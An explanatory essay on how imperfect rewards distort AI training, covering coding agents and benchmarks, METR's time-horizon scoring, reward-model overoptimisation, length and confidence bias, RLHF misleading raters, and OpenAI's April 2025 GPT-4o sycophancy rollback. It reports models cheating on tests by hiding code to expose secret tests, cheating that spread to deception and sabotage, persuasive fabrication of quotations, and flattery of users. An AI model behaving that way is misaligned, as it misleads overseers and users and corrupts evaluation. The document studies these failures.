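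These models made smaller edits when asked and lost no correctness, so the two goals weren't competing in this setting. But two thirds of the excess remained, and asking has worked less well elsewhere. When Kadam asked models for better code in a single attempt, an automatic analyser found more problems in the result. Goel and colleagues cite a study of whole projects in which requests for minimal changes barely helped.

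Training may still be responsible for the problem even where asking the model for restraint works. A reward for passing tests may teach a model to add extra checks in case a hidden test covers them, and the model may then add them whenever nobody asks it not to.

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) comes closer to the experiment we would want. It compares a model trained with an added reward for code quality, as measured by an automatic tool, with a control model trained without that reward. The added reward improved quality, and correctness was as good or better. Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to make smaller edits, without harming its general coding ability.

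Rewarding quality therefore improves it, at least in these cases, so quality isn't simply too hard to learn. We can't tell from either result whether training on tests alone makes quality worse than it was before training. A developer would need to know that before deciding to weaken the reward for passing tests.

### Results for newer models

The newest models in METR's comparisons date from 2025. Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. All 18 models ran in a coding tool from GitHub, which belongs to the authors' employer, Microsoft.

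On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and another 13% were documentation. More than four fifths of the patches changed a test file, even though such changes don't affect the benchmark score. The added tests were useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests.

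Leaving these tests in a patch would do little to raise a model's benchmark score, but that score isn't necessarily what the model was rewarded for in training. Developers may have rewarded tests and documentation separately, or the models may have picked up the habit from human code. Either way, these models still do unscored work, unlike the contractor in Holmström and Milgrom's example, who abandons it. Nobody reviewed the documentation, so it's unclear whether a maintainer would be satisfied with it.

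Goel and colleagues also looked for unneeded code by removing each block of a patch in turn and rerunning the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. By this standard, 89% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were necessary, compared with 86% in human patches.

This method relies on the same incomplete tests, so a block that handles a case the tests overlook will seem unnecessary. The researchers therefore tried a second standard, which also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as removing the human developer's fix. The comparison then reversed, from 2.3 points in the agents' favour to 4.5 points against them. But the second standard probably favours humans, because it uses the human patch as its reference. So the study can't show whether agents or people write leaner code, and it included no human judgements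 of the blocks.

The relationship between test scores and unneeded code also varied. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, models that solved more problems tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between the solution rate and the share of necessary code. Multitask distortion could produce that pattern, but so could many other differences among the 17 models, which came from four companies. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was only −0.10. In Kadam's own comparison of 13 current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code.

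Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write 150 tasks and set their own conditions for merging the resulting code. Tests check some conditions, and an AI judge with a rubric checks others. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. The instructions included each project's rules on testing and style, so it is less plausible here than in METR's first study that agents failed because they weren't told what maintainers wanted.

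These scores don't directly measure neglect of quality. A patch gets zero if it misses any condition the maintainer considers essential, including correctness. The published figures don't separate broken patches from working ones that a maintainer would reject. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them, which makes outside checks difficult. Epoch AI's page *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the later version of the benchmark "Not enough info."

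Maintainers also overlook flaws in the patches they accept. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined accepted changes by coding agents that were meant to make programs faster. Nine of 30 brought no significant improvement or made the program slower on its main workload. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the changes also passed on the old code, so they didn't show that the program had improved. A maintainer can tell whether a patch is clear by reading it, but usually has to run the program to find out whether it is faster. Like the bank managers who received figures on their staff, these maintainers would probably have made better decisions with a measurement.

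### Tests that reject correct work

The problem so far has mostly been tests that are too easy to pass, but tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and by their judgements 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the tasks the filter did not flag did not get the same scrutiny.

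Many of the faults penalise correct work. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention. Lu and colleagues describe this problem in coding benchmarks generally, with examples such as a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message. Other tasks have instructions that leave out a requirement or mislead the agent. But some tests are too loose and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

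These faults come from how the benchmark uses existing projects. A developer wrote the tests to check one fix, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. The tests are adequate for that fix but may reject another solution that works equally well.

The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is odd for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Loose tests could explain many of those passes. For the rest, the model must have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix from its training data, and the benchmark isn't supposed to reward either.

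If an overly strict test required a particular function name and only one attempt happened to use it, training would favour that attempt even if another had better code. If every attempt failed the test, all would score the same and the model would learn nothing from the task.

METR's second study assumed that SWE-bench Verified rarely rejects valid work. In a small, non-random check, the maintainers found this problem in one of 27 issues, and correcting for it barely changed the results. If wrongful rejection were more common, the agents would have produced more acceptable patches than METR counted, and the gap would be smaller. Finding out how often a fixed metric is wrong takes a lot of discretionary judgement. OpenAI, for example, used five engineers for each task.

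### Scoring a model that cheats

METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The choice of grader can change this figure greatly. In the March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of roughly 50 minutes when tests scored its patches and 8 minutes when maintainers did.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

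| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the rule for counting cheating determines whether tasks of this length are above, at or below the horizon.

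None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding it assumes the model would have done as well on that task as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on hard tasks. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.

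METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Better software for detecting cheating would help, but someone still has to define cheating. METR's definition includes any strategy that the task disallows, so whether a strategy counts depends on the task's instructions. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

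People reading an evaluation can choose to distrust all three numbers, but a training algorithm needs a score for every attempt and gives full credit to any cheating the grader misses. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks earned rewards. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by being deceptive and sabotaging work it was supposed to help with. Further training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation but left problems in its work as an agent.

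The researchers found three ways to reduce the spread of cheating to other behaviour: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises. With the third method, the model still cheated, but the habit spread much less, presumably because the model was no longer learning to break rules.

Multitask distortion doesn't explain this result well, because honesty in other situations wasn't competing with cheating for the model's effort. The interaction between the two came from what the model learned, and changing the instructions could weaken it even with the same reward. It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had told the model about the tricks beforehand.

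## Chat models trained on raters' preferences

Tests can check whether a program works, but not whether an explanation of inflation is clear or a condolence letter is tactful. For work like this, developers show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The rater can weigh tone, accuracy, detail and anything else that seems relevant. Having people judge every answer a training run produces would cost too much, so the developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices.

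### From pairwise choices to a fixed score

The reward model gives each answer a score, R. The usual formula, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) use in *A Long Way to Go*, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the probability.

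Suppose answer A is short and accurate, while answer B is longer and contains a mistake. A quarter of raters check the facts and choose A, and the rest choose B because it looks more thorough. The odds are three to one for B, so the reward model learns to score B higher by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3.

The developer then trains the chat model on this score, with the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor of e^(R/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If A and B were equally likely at first and λ is 1, the trained model gives B three times as often as A, which matches the raters' preferences. If λ is 0.1, it gives B about 59,000 times as often, so it makes the mistake almost every time even though a quarter of the raters objected to it.

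*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different chat models. The size of the score differences therefore matters as well as their order.

Each rater used discretionary judgement, but the reward model is a fixed metric, even though nobody wrote down its rule. A manager can adjust a bonus after seeing how an employee earned it, while the reward model keeps applying what it learned from old comparisons, even to new kinds of answers that raters might have disliked.

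### The point where the true score turns down

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises heavily for such a score. Paying people to judge answers at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

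They measured optimisation by *KL distance*, which is how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. To calculate it, one samples answers from the trained model, divides the probability that the trained model gives each answer by the probability that the original model gives it, and averages the natural logarithm of that ratio. If the trained model makes each of its answers 7.4 times as likely as the original model did, the distance is 2.

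One way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the highest-scoring one. The KL distance is then log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of this distance and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The values below use invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assume that the reward model's own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

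| Answers sampled | KL distance | d | Reward model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at about 150 samples, where d = α/2β = 2. Beyond that point, a developer who saw only the reward model's score would think the answers were still improving. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

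For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d), which peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score peaks at a KL distance of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than sampling for the same improvement, so distances can't be compared between the two methods. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results.

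A stronger KL penalty didn't help much in these experiments. The true score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made the model stop sooner. The penalty could prevent the decline, but so could ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the scores can't easily explain the decline. If the reward model's score were the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, a higher score would always mean a better answer on average, though by less than the score suggested. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

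If so, new comparisons should help, because they let raters judge the new kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β·d·log k to the true score. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would double the peak score from 1.79 to about 3.59, partly because training could go further before the score began to decline. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in each round, and the researchers did not test it.

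The gold model is not a perfect judge either. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and an answer about potholes at 0.55. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, not any gap between raters' choices and what people want.

A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the chat model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the responses. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

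### Longer answers

Raters often choose the longer of two answers, sometimes with good reason, since it may contain more information. Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. Only one set, WebGPT, which contains answers to general questions, used human raters' choices. Training on WebGPT increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

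The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions, where the answers were already near the length limit.

They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. The table shows how often simulated judges preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

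| Reward | WebGPT | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

These judges were language models, which may favour length themselves. However, the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the ones the length rule produced. Without the KL penalty, the length rule won only 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on conversations, though it still won 58% on technical questions. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

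Rewarding length resembles Holmström's example of a measure that rewards worthless activity along with useful work. Removing length from the measure can also remove useful information. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices also fell, from 62% to 53%. Another fix halved the correlation without reducing accuracy.

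Researchers have since proposed many corrections. Those listed in *CoLD* (2025) include a penalty proportional to length and a method that subtracts the average reward of answers of similar length. Under the second method, a 300-word answer's score of 2 would be reduced to 0.5 if other answers of about that length averaged 1.5.

Attempts to remove reward models' preference for length have had mixed results. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.53, and the best correction lowered this only to 0.47. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using normal and padded versions of correct answers. An older model gave the padded versions higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected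 training data to remove the preference for length, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Training can now improve chat scores without making answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178, while the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

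But a chat score may not show what else has changed. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

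Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure moving from length to another feature that the reward model scores highly. Another possible explanation is that qualifications and careful explanations take up words, so the length penalty made them compete with the rest of the answer for space. That would be multitask distortion in the economists' sense, with length as the limited resource.

They also prove that nobody can tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction succeeded or instead moved the problem or did harm, because the trained model may write answers outside that set. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the set wouldn't help. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out these failures. Those corrections may still work, but a lower correlation with length isn't enough to show it.

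### Confident answers

Raters also tend to trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly by language models, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on such ratings would reward accuracy only weakly.

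The researchers then told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own more careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the cautious answers had fewer.

Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't solve the problem, because tone affects that judgement too. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers inserted answers to a different request, the crowdworkers rated them lower than the proper answers more than 97% of the time.

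The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive was weaker. Llama 2, which had gone through extensive RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

In 2026, Fein and colleagues found a similar preference in all five of their reward models. Each model usually gave a wrong answer a lower score when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Starting a correct answer with this phrase reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

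Their fix averages the reward model's internal activity on hedged answers and on plain ones, and uses the difference between the averages as a direction that represents hedging. They remove the activity's component along that direction before the model calculates its score. This reduced the bias in every model. Afterwards, the reward models tended to favour plain answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on the others, which is roughly what a developer would want. As with length, a better reward model doesn't guarantee that the chat model trained on it will express the right amount of doubt.

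### Better persuasion and better work

If raters approve more of a model's answers after training, the answers may have improved, or the model may have become better at convincing raters that wrong answers are correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 60% overall. If training raises the share of correct answers to 75%, approval rises to 70%. Approval also rises to 70% if training instead leads raters to accept 60% of the wrong answers, though still only half the answers are correct. Telling the two cases apart requires an independent record of which answers are correct.

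*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with such a record. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, and a large set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and none of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

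For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. Since the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded the chat model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

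The share of correct answers hardly changed in any of the three settings, but the raters' judgements did.

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

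The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The raters didn't try less hard, either. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them a little more.

The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first. Its incorrect programs were more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so students relied more on simple tests. The programs often passed these tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set.

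Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The choice of reward therefore made a large difference, and reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the main result. The programming result, however, is better evidence about training on too few tests than about training on preferences, because its reward was a fixed metric from the start and left out readability, among other things.

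### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, the model could not work out the correct answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

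The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, the Llama model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why accuracy didn't improve, while the original model's age or lack of reasoning may have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

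*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. That is true of many rating jobs, but their own raters could at least search the passage for a quotation, so the reward model had less information than the raters it stood in for.

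The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but the reading experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The experiment is closer to an extreme case of the economic model, in which the reward depends on persuasiveness but not correctness. When both models could see the passage, answering correctly was a good way to earn the reward, and accuracy improved.

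The critics did not retest the other two settings or repeat the study with human raters. Their model could have become both more accurate and more convincing when wrong, and accuracy figures alone wouldn't show the second change. The programming result has held up better. The code shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions. This may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

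### How much of the gain is real

A natural reply is that preference training still improves most of what developers measure, so distortion reduces the gain without cancelling it. Likewise, in the earlier example, a moderate bonus for code made the programmer's documentation worse but still produced more surplus than a fixed wage.

Gao and colleagues' curves partly support the reply, because the true score rises a good deal before it falls. Raters' judgements also cover more than length and tone. In Hosking and colleagues' data, six of the ten types of error lowered the overall rating, and the other four were too rare to tell whether they did.

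However, much of the evidence for improvement comes from judges that may have the same faults as the reward model. When judged this way, Singhal and colleagues' length rule did about as well as a learned reward model. The score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8 without longer answers, so length doesn't explain that gain, but an AI judge might also favour a confident tone.

The increase from 49% to 72% in the corrected reading experiment is better evidence, because it was measured against an answer key. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ordinary preference training did not change factual accuracy. A reward model can check an argument against a supplied passage, but for a question with no source attached, it can use only its own knowledge. That may explain the difference, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

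The reply is therefore plausible for qualities the reward model can judge, as long as training stops early enough. It is weaker for factual accuracy when neither the rater nor the reward model can easily check the facts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting models and examining each model's answers after optimisation to see whether it has benefited. They also recommend reporting correctness together with any change in length, confidence and sycophancy.

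## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said that training had relied too much on users' immediate approval.

### Changes to training

OpenAI explained the incident in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on April 29, says that the company wanted the model's personality to feel more intuitive but "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin". He preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, which describes how the company trains and tests its updates.

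OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The signals and their relative weights determine how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, of ChatGPT's memory of the user and of more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

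The April post says that OpenAI already used votes to teach its models, so it isn't clear how much the new signal added.

### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update before releasing it, including A/B tests. In these tests, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
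|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B tests | Votes, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process | None |

The A/B tests were less independent evidence than they seemed, because they relied partly on the same kind of votes that training now rewarded.

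The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's rules well. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers didn't explicitly raise it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good figures because of a vague sense that something was wrong. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

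The testers were right this time, but one case can't show how reliable such impressions are. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers are uneasy about every bad update and a third of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 10 bad ones and 30 good ones, so a company that blocked every update they objected to would mostly block good ones. It could treat an objection as a reason to investigate. In this case, a few questions designed to invite flattery might have been enough to confirm the problem.

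OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How a new signal can weaken an old one

A developer can weaken a reward signal's influence without changing the signal itself. Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into a doubtful business, and a model produces a frank answer that explains the risks and a flattering one that praises her courage. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' votes score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. A third signal, which rewards up-to-date facts, scores both 0.6.

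The developer trains the model on a weighted average of these signals. The last column of the table assumes that the two answers were equally likely before training and that training follows the ideal formula for RLHF, with a penalty strength of 0.1.

| Weights | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
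| Primary 80%, facts 20% | 0.76 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Primary 80%, votes 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 | 17% |
| Primary 60%, votes 20%, facts 20% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 27% |
| Primary 50%, votes 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | 62% |

The primary signal always scores the frank answer 0.3 higher, but that difference has less effect as other signals make up more of the total. Even the signal for up-to-date facts, which neither rewards nor penalizes flattery, makes flattery slightly more common. Adding both new signals increases flattery by 22 percentage points, more than the two separate increases combined. This would fit OpenAI's suspicion that changes that looked beneficial individually caused the problem together.

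The effect depends on how the developer combines the signals. If it adds new signals without reducing the primary signal's weight, the signal for facts makes no difference, and only the votes encourage flattery. OpenAI's posts don't give the weights or the method, so "weakened" could mean that the new signals diluted the primary signal or outweighed it.

In the multitask model, frankness and pleasing the user are substitutes here because one answer can't both endorse the plan and advise against it. They hardly conflict for a request such as a recipe. The votes are also an imperfect measure, since the user votes long before she finds out what happens to her savings. The votes may still deserve some weight. In the economic model, adding a measure can't hurt a principal who chooses the best weights, because she can give it a weight of zero. But it could hurt a developer that can't see what the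 new measure is displacing.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users reward agreeable answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found early evidence of this in 15,000 of Anthropic's preference comparisons (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They used a language model to label each pair of answers for 23 features and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

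The researchers then wrote answers to 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the correction with an explanation, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

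Using this reward model to select the best of several answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, but reinforcement learning increased some forms. OpenAI's primary signal may therefore have limited sycophancy somewhat.

The crowdworkers in that study judged replies to other people, whereas ChatGPT users vote on replies to themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the ChatGPT users' situation. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed the user's actions or one that didn't. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic model on seven-point scales.

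| Outcome | Difference in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.61 | +13% |

A developer who used these quality ratings as a reward would have encouraged answers that made people less willing to apologise. But nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. In two further experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. The sycophantic answers had larger effects in these experiments, reducing willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%, and participants again rated them as higher in quality. Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling participants that a person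 had written the answer significantly changed the effect on their judgement.

These experiments had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral answers as approval. The experiments therefore compared flattery with disapproval, and participants may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed praise.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) provide some evidence for that interpretation. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested an ordinary version without such instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 60% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the objective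 version lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary version for trust. But the sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one.

If ChatGPT users react similarly, votes may penalise frankness without rewarding extra flattery. That would explain why a model trained on votes becomes less frank, but not why it would become as flattering as the April update. The instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which of the two people disliked.

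People don't always prefer the more agreeable assistant. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on a technical problem rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for engagement and for how much it seemed to improve their work. But one participant rated it unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken theory the participant still believed. People working on a task may get some evidence of whether the advice helps, which someone asking about a quarrel may not get until much later.

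Asking users a more specific question might also reveal what their votes don't show. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than the others. OpenAI's A/B tests might have looked less encouraging if the company had asked users whether the model was flattering them. However, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

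### Doubts about the explanation

These studies make OpenAI's account plausible, but they don't show that votes caused the April incident. The company calls its account an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". The most direct test would be to train the same update with and without the new signal and compare how sycophantic the two models are. OpenAI could run this test, but outsiders don't have the data or the reward signals.

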